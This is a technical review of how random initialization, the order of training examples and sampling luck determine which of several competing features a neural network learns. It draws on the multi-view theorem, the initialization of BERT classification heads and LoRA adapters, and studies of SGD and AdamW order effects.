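The model also assumes constant signals and leaves out batch noise and interference between features. In the small networks of *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026), the features that survive start close to their final form, but training eliminates other candidates that start equally close, mostly at neurons that many features share. Later training can also erase an early advantage. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) varied the scale of the starting weights in image classifiers along with many other settings, and concluded that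 the starting weights' effect on performance depends on whether the rest of the training procedure preserves it.

### The multi-view theorem

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proved in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* that starting weights can determine which of two features a nonlinear network learns. They call such features views. For example, a network could recognize a car by its wheels or its headlights, and most photographs of cars show both.

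The data have $k$ classes, and each class $i$ has two views, $v_{i,1}$ and $v_{i,2}$. All views are unit vectors at right angles to one another. An input consists of many patches, a few of which contain a view multiplied by a coefficient $z_p$. Most inputs contain both views of their class, but a small fraction $\mu$ contain one view clearly and the other only faintly.

The network has $m$ neurons per class, and the score for a class is the sum of its neurons' responses over all patches. The response of a neuron with weights $w$ to a patch $x_p$ depends on the inner product $z = \langle w, x_p\rangle$. It is zero for negative $z$, $z^q/(q\varrho^{q-1})$ up to a small threshold $\varrho$, and linear above it. Training uses the whole sample at every step, so data order has no effect.

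Two quantities determine which view wins:

$$\Lambda_{i,\ell} = \max_{r}\left[\langle w_{i,r}^{(0)}, v_{i,\ell}\rangle\right]^+, \qquad S_{i,\ell} = \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\sim \mathcal{Z}_m}\Big[\mathbb{1}_{y=i}\sum_{p} z_p^{\,q}\Big].$$

$\Lambda_{i,\ell}$ is the largest initial correlation between view $\ell$ and any neuron of class $i$, or zero if all are negative. $S_{i,\ell}$ is the strength of the view in $\mathcal{Z}_m$, the training examples that contain both views, and the sum runs over the patches with that view. The network learns view $\ell$ and misses the other view, which has the index $3-\ell$, if

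$$S_{i,\ell}\,\Lambda_{i,\ell}^{\,q-2} \;\geq\; S_{i,3-\ell}\,\Lambda_{i,3-\ell}^{\,q-2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{(\log m)^2}\right)^{q-2}.$$

The proof requires $q \geq 3$, a large enough number of classes, a small step size and inputs of very high dimension. The starting weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, where $\sigma_0^{q-2} = 1/k$. For $q = 4$, the number of neurons per class can range from a power of $\log k$ to roughly $k$. At most about $k^{1.2}$ examples in a much larger training sample can be single-view.

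The condition follows from the way a weak response grows. Below the threshold, the slope of the response is proportional to $z^{q-1}$, so a view's correlation $a$ with its best neuron follows roughly

$$\frac{da}{dt} = c\,S\,a^{q-1}, \qquad\text{which takes off at}\qquad T \approx \frac{1}{(q-2)\,c\,S\,a(0)^{q-2}}$$

for some constant $c$. View 1 takes off first if $S_1 a_1(0)^{q-2}$ is greater than $S_2 a_2(0)^{q-2}$. This is the theorem's condition without the safety margin in the last bracket.

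A head start matters far more here than under exponential growth. With $q = 4$ and starting values of 0.001 and 0.002, feature 1 needs a signal four times as strong to keep up with feature 2, instead of 11% stronger. If the signals are equal, the slower feature has grown by only 15% when the faster one takes off. From then on, the network classifies most examples correctly, so they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. It uses noise to memorize the remaining single-view examples and never learns the missing view.

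The number of neurons affects how often the weaker view wins. Each $\Lambda$ is a maximum over $m$ random values, so the two views usually have similar $\Lambda$s. With 100 neurons per class, the logarithm of their ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.24. For $q = 4$, a lead of one standard deviation lets a view win against one that is up to about 60% stronger in the data. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the weaker view wins with probability at least $m^{-O(1)}$, so its chance may shrink as the network gets wider, but no faster than a power of the width.

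Networks trained from different starting weights learn different views but have nearly the same accuracy. Each network has zero training error, and its test error is always between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$ because it fails on single-view examples that show the view it didn't learn.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested real image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, which has pictures in 100 categories, ten networks had a mean accuracy of 76.4%, and averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 81.1%. A single network trained to imitate the averaged outputs reached 79.0%. One network can therefore learn more than it usually does from the labels alone, which is consistent with the theorem. But these experiments used random batches and random cropping, so unlike the theorem, they don't isolate the effect of initialization.

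### Winning inside a neuron and winning in the network

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found a similar competition in networks that add two numbers and take the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. Each neuron starts with a mixture of waves of different frequencies and learns a wave of a single frequency. He and colleagues prove that the frequency that starts with the largest magnitude and the best alignment between the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights comes to dominate.

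However, for $p = 23$ their network had 512 neurons and only 11 possible frequencies. The starting weights determined which frequency each neuron learned, but the network as a whole learned all 11. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) instead reports that some frequencies disappear from the whole network. Frequencies with a strong initial signal and a large initial gradient were more likely to survive, but neither guaranteed survival.

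*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves a related result for attention heads, which are parallel units within a layer of a language model. In a simplified model with three heads and three features, training from very small random weights concentrates each feature in one head. The heads compete to carry each feature, but learning one feature does not hinder learning another, because the error is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature. A different seed would move the features to other heads without changing the network's predictions.

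### The random output layer in fine-tuning

When BERT becomes a classifier with two labels, only the new output layer starts with random weights. It multiplies the model's summary of the input, a vector $h$ of 1,024 numbers in the large version, by one random vector per label. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be these vectors, $p_1$ the predicted probability of label 1, and $y_1$ the correct value, 0 or 1. The gradient of the error with respect to the summary is

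$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = (p_1 - y_1)\,(w_1 - w_2).$$

The pretrained layers receive information about the labels only through this expression. The first step pushes the summary of every example with label 1 along the random vector $d = w_1 - w_2$, and the summary of every other example in the opposite direction. Training therefore initially strengthens features that line up with $d$ in the helpful direction, weakens those that line up the wrong way, and hardly changes those at right angles to $d$.

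*How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) describes the two factors as the "energy" and the "direction" of the change in features. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses the same process in a linear model, with one matrix for the pretrained layers and another for the output layer. The random weights determine the direction. Adam changes the details because its first updates depend mainly on the sign of each gradient, but those signs still come from $d$.

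The output layer learns at the same time, which limits the effect of its starting weights. Let $b$ be the strength with which the pretrained layers express a feature, and $c$ the output layer's weight on it, scaled so that both grow at the same rate:

$$\frac{db}{dt} = s\,c, \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = s\,b.$$

The sum $b + c$ then grows exponentially while the difference shrinks, so the feature's contribution $bc$ soon becomes proportional to $(b_0 + c_0)^2$. If the pretrained layers express two features equally strongly, the effective log head start is

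$$L_0 = 2\ln\frac{b_0 + c_1}{b_0 + c_2},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the starting values of $c$ for the two features. BERT's random weights make them typically about 0.02 in size, with either sign. For $c_1 = 0.02$ and $c_2 = -0.02$, $L_0$ is only 0.08 if $b_0 = 1$, but 0.81 if $b_0 = 0.1$. According to this calculation, the random output layer matters mainly for features that the pretrained model expresses weakly. For the others, the inherited weights matter more.

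The first gradient can point in one fewer random direction than there are labels. With more labels, a useful feature is therefore less likely to be badly aligned with all of these directions, so the initialization seed should matter less. In the fine-tuning experiments of Pecher and colleagues, initialization did matter less on tasks with more labels. Data order also mattered less on those tasks, so something other than the output layer's geometry must have contributed.

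One can also train the output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole model. This replaces most of the layer's random starting direction with one learned from the data, but it also reduces the error, which shrinks the gradient that would adapt the pretrained features. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* therefore recommends stopping this first stage before it converges if the pretrained features do not suit the new task well.

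### The random matrix in LoRA

In LoRA, the random matrix $A$ acts on the features that enter a layer. Since the other adapter matrix, $B$, starts at zero, the first two-part step is easy to follow. The gradient changes $B$ by $-\eta\frac{\alpha}{r}GA^\top$, and multiplying by $\frac{\alpha}{r}A$ gives the change in the layer's full weight matrix:

$$\Delta W = -\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 G\,A^\top A.$$

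Ordinary fine-tuning would change it by $-\eta G$. LoRA thus passes the same gradient through the random filter $A^\top A$. A feature that enters the layer along the unit vector $u$ gets through with a factor of $|Au|^2$. Apart from overlap between the filtered features, feature 1 has a log head start of

$$L_0 = \ln\frac{|Au_1|^2}{|Au_2|^2}.$$

This is the output-layer formula with $b_0 = 0$, so no pretrained strength dilutes the random part. If $A$ has independent normal entries and the two features are at right angles, the standard deviation of $L_0$ over seeds depends only on the rank $r$. It is 3.1 for rank 1, 0.75 for rank 8 and 0.25 for rank 64. A lead of one standard deviation is a factor of 23 at rank 1, but only 1.3 at rank 64. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) notes that the original LoRA paper used a normal distribution, while common software uses a uniform one. The choice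 of distribution makes little difference for features spread over many inputs.

In *When Is Rank-1 Enough?*, Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026) studied LoRA at its lowest possible rank, 1, in an image-captioning model. They argue that a random direction is almost at right angles to any useful one, with a typical cosine of 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions. They therefore replaced the random start with the average difference between the model's internal representations of text and images. This scored 140.6 on a standard measure of caption quality, compared with 98.1 for ordinary rank-1 LoRA and 138.5 for rank 8.

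The chosen direction may not explain the whole gap between the two rank-1 methods, because the new method also reverses the default initialization by starting with a nonzero $B$ and a zero $A$. Its first update is therefore proportional to $BB^\top G$, which filters the layer's outputs instead of its inputs. Starting with a random $B$ and a zero $A$ would give a fairer baseline for testing the chosen direction.

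Adapters with different weights can still learn the same features. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared adapters from 15 seeds in a model that predicts brain activity. The weight changes from two seeds were almost at right angles (cosine 0.026), because every change passes through the matrix $A$, which had moved little from its random starting values. Yet the adapters computed nearly the same function, apparently because the random matrices let through enough of every useful feature. Combining one seed's adapter with another seed's output layer hardly reduced accuracy, and averaging predictions over seeds barely improved it.

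*Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates* (2026) shows that the random starting weights can still matter after the first step. It splits the adapter's output into one part from the initial $A$ and another from later updates. The first part can build up during training because it passes through $B$, which keeps changing. The paper treats this part as noise and reduces it by starting with a smaller $A$.

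Few recent experiments vary only the random starting weights. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* comes close because its three seeds shared a data order, but they also changed dropout. Accuracy on BLINK, a test of visual perception, had a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point across the seeds. The experiment did not test which features the models used. A direct test would train models with each combination of several adapter initializations and data orders, then compare them on an out-of-distribution test. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that computes the starting matrices from the pretrained weights, could serve as a control because its starting adapter weights are not random.

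## How the order of examples favours one feature over another

In the growth model above, each feature had a constant training signal. In practice, every batch contains a different mix of examples, so one of two equally useful features can grow faster for a while because of the data order. Order also matters because each update changes the gradients of later batches, and because training ends before further updates can erase the effects of the last ones.

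### Luck in the early batches

Suppose two features each predict the label correctly on 90% of the training examples and make their mistakes independently. On each example, a feature's signal is +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, so both features have an average signal $s$ of 0.8. The difference between the two signals is +2 when only feature 1 is right, −2 when only feature 2 is right, and 0 when they agree. They disagree on 18% of the examples, so the variance $\sigma^2$ of the difference is 0.18 × 4 = 0.72.

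While both features are weak, each batch adds its average signal, multiplied by the step size $\eta$, to the logarithm of a feature's strength. After $k$ batches of $b$ examples, the log ratio of the two strengths is

$$L_k = L_0 + \eta k\,\Delta s + \varepsilon_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_k) \approx \frac{\eta^2 k\,\sigma^2}{b}.$$

Here $L_0$ is the head start from the initialization, $\Delta s$ is the difference in average signal over the whole training sample, and $\varepsilon_k$, the only term that reordering changes, is the noise from the batches that came first.

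Let the step size be 0.01, the batch size 16 and the starting strength 0.001, and let the contest end when a feature reaches a strength of 1. This takes about

$$k^* = \frac{\ln(1/0.001)}{\eta s} = \frac{6.91}{0.008} \approx 860$$

steps, and the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.06. Over the same period, a real difference between the features adds up to $8.6\,\Delta s$. It outweighs a typical amount of noise once $\Delta s$ exceeds 0.007, for example when one feature is right on 90.4% of the sample and the other on 90.0%. The order of the examples can therefore decide only very close contests.

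Features that almost always agree receive almost the same signal from every batch. In MNLI, one example in 1,500 contradicts the word-overlap heuristic. The first 14,000 examples contain about nine of these exceptions on average, and one shuffle could easily put six there and another twelve. But if word overlap and sentence structure agree on all the other examples, $\sigma^2$ is only 0.0027, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.004 instead of 0.06.

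Whether a lead of 0.06 matters depends on how the features grow. With exponential growth, the network would learn a mixture of 51.6% of one feature and 48.4% of the other. With the faster growth in the multi-view theorem (for $q = 4$), a feature that starts 6% ahead becomes very large by the time the other has tripled. The noise formula assumes exponential growth, so it gives only a rough size for the noise in a network with this faster growth.

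### Cancellation within an epoch

By the end of an epoch, the network has seen the whole sample, including the batches that favoured feature 1 and those that favoured feature 2. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated how this affects the noise, which they define as a batch's gradient minus the gradient of the whole sample. If the weights stay fixed, the noise terms of the $M$ batches in an epoch must add up to zero. Any two of them therefore have a correlation of $-1/(M-1)$. Adding up the first $k$ terms gives

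$$\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_k) = \frac{\eta^2 k\,\sigma^2}{b}\left(1 - \frac{k}{M}\right).$$

This variance grows until the middle of the epoch and then falls back to zero. The weights move during real training, but Kühn and Rosenow found that the predicted correlations still closely matched those they measured in a network late in training, over 20 epochs of 1,000 steps each.

Batch noise can therefore decide the contest between features only if the contest ends partway through an epoch, and its effect can be largest in the first epoch of a large training set. With 160,000 training examples, the noise at step 860 has a standard deviation of 0.060. With 16,000 examples, the epoch is nearly over by then, and the standard deviation is 0.023. With 1,600 examples, the contest lasts more than eight epochs, and only the unfinished ninth epoch contributes noise, with a standard deviation of 0.010.

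### Updates that do not commute

This cancellation is exact only if a batch has the same gradient whenever it arrives. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of two batches at the weights $\theta$, and let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be their Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives that describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. A step on batch A moves the weights by $-\eta g_A$, which changes the gradient of batch B to about $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$. The two possible orders therefore lead to

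$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B g_A,$$
$$\theta_{BA} \approx \theta - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_A g_B.$$

The first-order terms are the same, and subtracting leaves

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} = \eta^2\,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B) + O(\eta^3).$$

A small example shows how the order of examples can favour one feature. Suppose a linear model recognizes cars by adding a weight for wheels and a weight for headlights. Both weights start at zero, the correct score is 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1. Photograph A shows only wheels, and photograph B shows both. If A comes first, it raises the wheel weight to 0.1. The error on B is then 0.9, so B adds 0.09 to each weight. If B comes first, it raises both weights to 0.1, and A then adds 0.09 to the wheel weight alone. The wheel weight ends at 0.19 in either order, but the headlight weight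 ends at 0.09 when A comes first and 0.1 when B does. The difference is $\eta^2$, and it arises because training on A first increases the wheel weight, which leaves less error on B for the headlight weight to correct.

Over a whole epoch, every batch changes the gradients of all the batches after it:

$$\theta_M \approx \theta_0 - \eta\sum_i g_i + \eta^2\sum_{i<j} H_j\,g_i.$$

The first sum contains the same terms in every order, so it adds no noise. The order has its effect through the second sum, as Beneventano (2023) also concludes in *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement*.

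Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, tested whether the formula can predict which of two datasets a language model should see first. If $g_E$ is the gradient on a third dataset used for evaluation, training on A and then B should give a lower loss on that dataset than the reverse order whenever $g_E \cdot (H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$ is negative. Sweeney computed this quantity before training and then trained in both orders. With one step per dataset, the prediction was right in 98.1% of comparisons for instruction tuning and 98.9% for training on preferences. With 20 steps per dataset, accuracy fell to 73.1% and 72.2%. In another set of 1,020 trials, it was 65.3% after 50 steps, against 50% for guessing. The formula predicts the effect of order well over short stretches of training, but much less well by the end of a long run.

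### Orders that repeat

LeDoux (2026) argues in *The Order Is The Message* that the sum of these second-order effects grows in proportion to the number of steps if they point in a consistent direction, but only with the square root of that number if their directions are random. Fresh shuffling makes the directions close to random.

LeDoux tested the idea with a small transformer on the modular addition task from the previous section, here with remainders after division by 9,973. The training sample had 300,000 number pairs, about 0.3% of those possible. Four runs started from the same weights and used the same examples, but in different orders:

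| Order of the examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the remainder of the first number after division by 99, then by the number itself | 99.5% after 487 epochs |
| One random order, repeated every epoch | 99.5% after 659 epochs |
| A new random order every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by the correct answer | 0.01% (chance) after 5,000 epochs |

In the sorted run that succeeded, the order also determined which wave frequencies the network used. From the third epoch on, the strongest frequency was 101 cycles over the 9,973 numbers. This wave repeats every 98.7 numbers, so first numbers 99 apart, which are consecutive in the sorted order, fall at almost the same point of the wave. LeDoux repeated the run with six seeds, which changed the starting weights and the training pairs, and 101 was the strongest frequency every time. One of the six runs never got beyond 25%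 accuracy, apparently because its starting weights made it hard to add the other frequencies needed for the solution.

The result shows that order can select a feature regardless of the starting weights, but an ordinary data-order seed has a much weaker effect. Such a seed usually produces a new shuffle every epoch, and the network that received new shuffles memorized its training examples without learning any clear frequency. The run with a repeated random order is closer to the usual case. Its strongest frequency was 2,205 by the seventh epoch, which LeDoux attributes to the particular permutation. Crossing several permutations with several initializations would test this attribution.

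Large blocks of similar data also make order effects consistent. Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (2025), in *Commute Your Domains*, trained a small GPT-2 model on English and Russian. They raised the share of one language for 4,000 steps, then raised the share of the other by the same amount for the next 4,000, so the total amount of each language did not change. Compared with training on a constant even mix, the model generally ended up better at the language it had seen more of in the second half. The losses were around 3 and changed by 0.004 to 0.035. The commutator formula predicted the direction of the changes at three of four starting points. However, we would expect the same pattern if recent examples simply affect the model more.

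### The trace of the last examples

A simple model shows why they would. Near a minimum $\theta^*$ with curvature $\lambda$ along some direction, a step with batch noise $\xi_t$ changes the distance from the minimum according to

$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta^* = (1 - \eta\lambda)(\theta_t - \theta^*) - \eta\,\xi_t.$$

After $T$ steps, the distance is therefore

$$\theta_T - \theta^* = (1-\eta\lambda)^T(\theta_0 - \theta^*) - \eta\sum_{j=0}^{T-1}(1-\eta\lambda)^{j}\,\xi_{T-1-j}.$$

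Each batch's contribution shrinks by the same factor at every later step, as does that of the starting weights. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.01, half of a batch's effect is gone after 69 steps. The starting weights can still determine which minimum the network reaches, but the most recent batches determine where it ends up near that minimum.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) observed this pattern in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*. Their main task was to predict from census data whether a person in California earned more than $50,000. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units for 300 epochs and measured how unequally the networks treated women and men. Their measure, average odds, is the average of the gaps between the two groups in true-positive rate and false-positive rate. They did 50 runs varying only the initialization, 50 varying only the data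 order and 50 varying both.

At the end of training, the fairness scores varied about as much when only the data order changed as when both the order and the initialization changed. They varied far less when only the initialization changed. Ganesh and colleagues also compared how the score rose and fell between epochs 100 and 300. Two runs with the same sequence of shuffles but different starting weights had an average correlation of 0.94, while two runs with the same starting weights but different shuffles had a correlation of 0.04. A correlation over time ignores any constant difference between two runs, so 0.94 alone would not rule out a lasting effect of initialization. However, the scores varied so little at epoch 300 when only the initialization changed that any such effect must have been weak.

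Ganesh and colleagues then took 1,000 checkpoints from different runs and epochs and trained each for one more epoch on the same sequence of 1,070 batches. Afterwards, the fairness scores were close together, regardless of the earlier training. They could also control the scores by reordering the training examples. When the last batches contained equal numbers of women with high and low incomes, one epoch made the networks about as fair as established methods for reducing bias did, with little change in overall performance.

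These fluctuations mostly affect rare cases. Women with high incomes were the smallest group in the training data, and they were almost twice as likely as members of any other group to have their prediction change at some point after epoch 100, even though overall performance stayed stable.

This is strong evidence for a recency effect, but weaker evidence about which features a network learns, because an effect that one more epoch can replace is not a lasting choice between two rules. The small networks may also have learned nearly the same function from every initialization, in which case no two features were closely enough matched for the starting weights to affect which one was learned. Ganesh and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation.

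Recency and cancellation also act in different directions of weight space. Kühn and Rosenow found that in steep directions, where a batch's effect on the weights fades in much less than an epoch, the noise acts as if successive batches were independent. In flat directions the effect lasts more than an epoch, so the positive and negative noise terms largely cancel and the weights vary less than they would under independent noise.

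### Optimizers with a memory

The calculations so far use plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each update depends only on the current weights and batch. AdamW, a version of Adam widely used to train language models, also keeps running averages of past gradients. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (Liu and Li, 2026) shows that these averages can delay a batch's effect or temporarily amplify it, even when training is stable.

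This memory makes order matter more over short stretches of training. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, considers a stretch of $K$ steps so short that the gradients hardly change. With plain SGD, each gradient counts equally, and swapping two of them makes no first-order difference. With momentum, each step follows a running average that keeps a fraction $\beta$ of its old value. By the end of the stretch, the gradient at position $r$ has moved the weights with a total weight of

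$$1 - \beta^{K-r+1}.$$

For 16 steps and $\beta = 0.9$, the share of each gradient applied to the weights by the end falls from 0.815 for the first gradient to 0.1 for the last, because most of the last gradient is still in the running average. Within such a stretch, early examples therefore count more than late ones, the reverse of recency. Over longer periods, the rest of each gradient is applied too, and earlier contributions fade as in the model above.

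The differences between orders are therefore proportional to $\eta$ with momentum or AdamW and to $\eta^2$ with SGD, so their variances should be proportional to $\eta^2$ and $\eta^4$ respectively. Sweeney tested this by repeatedly restarting a one-billion-parameter language model from the same saved state with different orders and step sizes. The measured exponents for the variance were 1.83 for AdamW, 2.00 for momentum and 4.00 for SGD.

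Sweeney also measured how often order noise could mislead someone who compares two training sets. One set mixed mathematics and code evenly, and the other mixed them 70/30. Sweeney trained Llama-3.2-1B on each mix for 512 AdamW steps using LoRA, with 25 data orders per mix.

| Step size | Difference in average loss | Standard deviation between orders | Single comparisons with the wrong sign | Orders needed per mix |
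|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | +0.00159 | 0.00111 | 16.5% | 8 |
| 0.0001 | +0.00083 | 0.00168 | 33.0% | 65 |
| 0.0002 | −0.00127 | 0.00422 | 43.7% | 174 |

The last column comes from Sweeney's formula for detecting a difference of this size 80% of the time. All the differences in loss are small, so the experiment shows that the order of examples can reverse a close comparison, but not that it greatly changes a model.

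An effect proportional to $\eta$ can also be small in a contest between features. In the example with 860 steps, momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ only delays the influence of roughly the last ten batches. If the contest ended exactly at the end of an epoch, where ordinary batch noise cancels, the delay would leave noise with a standard deviation of about 0.004. LeDoux attributed about 85% of the gradient accumulated over an epoch to order, even with fresh shuffling, but Sweeney notes that a large share of the gradient need not mean a large effect on the final weights.

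### Comparing the two seeds

The growth model makes it possible to compare the data-order seed with the initialization seed. Suppose that $m$ separate hidden units carry each feature, and that the standard deviation of their starting contributions is about 70% of the mean. Averaging over more units makes the two features' starting strengths more similar, and the log head start $L_0$ has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{m}$. For batch noise, inserting the length of the contest $k^*$ into the first variance formula gives

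$$\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_{k^*}) \approx \frac{\eta}{b}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{s}\,\ln\frac{A}{a(0)},$$

where $a(0)$ is the starting strength and $A$ the strength at which the contest ends. In the example the standard deviation is 0.062, so the two seeds have equal influence when $m$ is roughly 250. With fewer units, initialization matters more. With more units, order does. The table shows how this balance point changes when the contest ends early in the first epoch.

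| Step size | Batch size | Steps to a decision | Standard deviation from order | Units per feature for equal influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16 | 860 | 0.062 | 260 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 8,600 | 0.020 | 2,600 |
| 0.01 | 256 | 860 | 0.016 | 4,100 |

The model predicts that small step sizes and large batches shift influence from data order to initialization. The starting weights give the same head start in all three rows, but a slower contest or a larger batch averages over more examples, which reduces the noise from their order. At a batch size of 256, 860 steps require 220,000 examples, so a smaller training set would be used up before then, and cancellation within epochs would reduce the noise further. If a developer raises the step size in proportion to the batch size, however, $\eta/b$ stays constant and the balance does not shift.

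The figure of 250 units is a rough estimate. If the starting strengths are sums of squared normal weights, as in the LoRA calculation, the standard deviation of $L_0$ is $2/\sqrt{m}$ and the balance point rises to about 1,000 units. The estimate also leaves out the second-order effects of example order, which do not cancel at the end of an epoch.

As with the failed BERT runs, the seeds interact in determining the outcome even when their contributions to $L$ simply add up. Suppose the features are exactly tied in the sample, both contributions are roughly normal, and the feature with the lead takes everything. If a seed causes a fraction $\rho$ of the variance of $L$, its main effect on the winner accounts for

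$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$$

of the variance in the outcome. At the balance point $\rho$ is ½ for both seeds, so each main effect accounts for a third and the interaction for the remaining third. With 64 units per feature, initialization accounts for 59%, order for 13% and the interaction for 28%. A head start that is large enough wins with almost any order, but a small one can win with one order and lose with another.

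Ganesh and colleagues varied the batch size and the step size, but their results cannot test the prediction. With batches of 1,024 examples or a step size of 0.0001, the networks had not converged after 300 epochs. Their fairness score also depends mainly on the latest batches, whereas the prediction is about competition between features early in training. Researchers could test it by repeating the crossed design at several batch sizes, training every network to the same error, and recording which of two tied features each network uses.

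## When the luck of the sample outweighs a real difference between features

The training sample is drawn at random before either seed takes effect. A small sample can make the worse of two features look like the better one. Every network trained on that sample then receives the same misleading signal, regardless of its starting weights or the order of the examples.

### How often a sample ranks two features wrongly

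Suppose feature 1 predicts the label correctly slightly more often than feature 2 in the population, and let $\delta$ be the gap between their accuracies. Examples on which both are right or both are wrong don't affect the comparison. Score an example +1 if only feature 1 is right, −1 if only feature 2 is right, and 0 otherwise. If the features disagree in this way on a fraction $q$ of examples, the score has a mean of $\delta$ and a variance of $q - \delta^2$. The gap in a sample of $n$ examples is the average score, so its standard deviation is

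$$\sqrt{\frac{q-\delta^2}{n}}.$$

For large enough samples the gap is roughly normal, and the weaker feature looks better with probability

$$P \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{q-\delta^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If the features have accuracies of 0.90 and 0.89 and make their mistakes independently for any given label, then $q$ is 0.90 × 0.11 + 0.10 × 0.89 = 0.188.

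| Sample size | Expected disagreements | Standard deviation of the gap (points) | Weaker feature looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 30 | 3.4 | 38.5% |
| 1,000 | 188 | 1.4 | 23.3% |
| 5,100 | 959 | 0.6 | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 1,880 | 0.4 | 1.1% |

About 7% of samples of 160 examples produce a tie, which counts as half a wrong ranking. When the features disagree, the better one is right only 52.7% of the time, so ranking them from 160 examples is like judging a slightly biased coin from about 30 tosses. Ranking them correctly 95% of the time takes about 5,100 examples, or about 20,000 if the gap is half a point instead of one.

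The result depends on how the two features' mistakes overlap. If feature 2 is never right when feature 1 is wrong, $q$ equals $\delta$, and feature 2 cannot come out ahead in any sample. The features tie only in samples where they never disagree. With a gap of one percentage point, this happens in 20% of samples of 160 examples and almost never in samples of 1,000.

Word overlap and sentence structure in MNLI are close to this case, but $q$ is much smaller because only one training example in 1,500 contradicts the overlap heuristic. A random sample of 1,000 has a 51% chance of containing none of these examples, and a sample of 10,000 has a 0.1% chance. If two features agree on every training example, the sample provides no evidence for one over the other, and which one the network learns depends on the seeds and on which is easier to learn.

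The more features there are to compare, the more likely a sample is to rank the wrong one first. If one feature is right 90% of the time and has 20 independent rivals at 89%, it comes first in only about 22% of samples of 1,000, compared with 77% when it has a single rival. *Feature Selection from High-Dimensional Data with Very Low Sample Size* (2020) therefore distinguishes the best set of features in the population from the best set in a finite sample. A small sample can also hide large differences. *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data* (2024) reports that when random forests, which combine many decision trees, were trained on less data, their importance scores became more equal, so the gap between important and unimportant features looked smaller than it was.

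### Sample luck compared with the two seeds

In the growth model's log ratio, $L_0 + \eta k\,\Delta s + \varepsilon_k$, the sample enters through $\Delta s$, which is twice the gap in accuracy between the features. In the earlier example of two features that are each right 90% of the time, $\Delta s$ varies between samples with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.72/n}$. Over the 860 steps of that contest, the contributions to the log ratio have these standard deviations:

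| Training examples | From the sample | From the data order |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.182 | 0.010 |
| 16,000 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| 160,000 | 0.018 | 0.060 |

If 250 units carry each feature, initialization contributes about 0.063 in all three rows. A real gap of one percentage point contributes 0.17. With 1,600 examples, the luck of the sample therefore has about as large an effect as a real one-point gap. Its effect is three times that of initialization and 18 times that of order. With 160,000 examples, the sample matters least.

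In the last two rows, the contest ends within the first epoch, after about 13,800 examples. Those examples are a random draw from the population in both cases, so the two variances add up to the same total. A larger dataset only shifts variance from the selection of the sample to the selection of its first batches.

Sample size has a similar effect on in-context learning. Pecher and colleagues found that the choice of examples mattered less as the prompt included more of them, while the importance of their order did not change consistently.

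### Ease of learning also counts

These calculations account only for predictive strength, but networks also learn some features more easily than others. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) separates a feature's predictive strength in the dataset from its availability, meaning how easily a model can extract and use it. Availability has no agreed mathematical definition. The paper varies it with parity features, which depend on whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and measures it by the string's length.

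Availability can outweigh a large difference in predictive strength. In an experiment from *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), a network relied more on an easy feature that was right 80% of the time than on a parity feature that was right 90% of the time. Sampling luck is unlikely to explain this, because a ten-point gap is more than six standard deviations even in a sample of 1,000.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports a similar preference in image classifiers. The bird in each picture predicted the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how well the background predicted it. They tested the classifiers on pictures in which the bird and background predicted different labels. The background influenced the classifiers more than it would have influenced an optimal classifier.

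A near tie therefore need not occur where two features predict equally well. Suppose a network learns the harder feature only if its lead in the sample exceeds $\tau$. The chance that the network learns the easier one is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{(\tau-\delta)\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{q-\delta^2}}\right).$$

If $\tau$ is 10 points and the true accuracies are 91% and 80%, about a quarter of samples of 1,000 show a gap smaller than $\tau$. Sampling luck matters as much here as it does when the features are equally easy, even though their true accuracies differ by 11 points.

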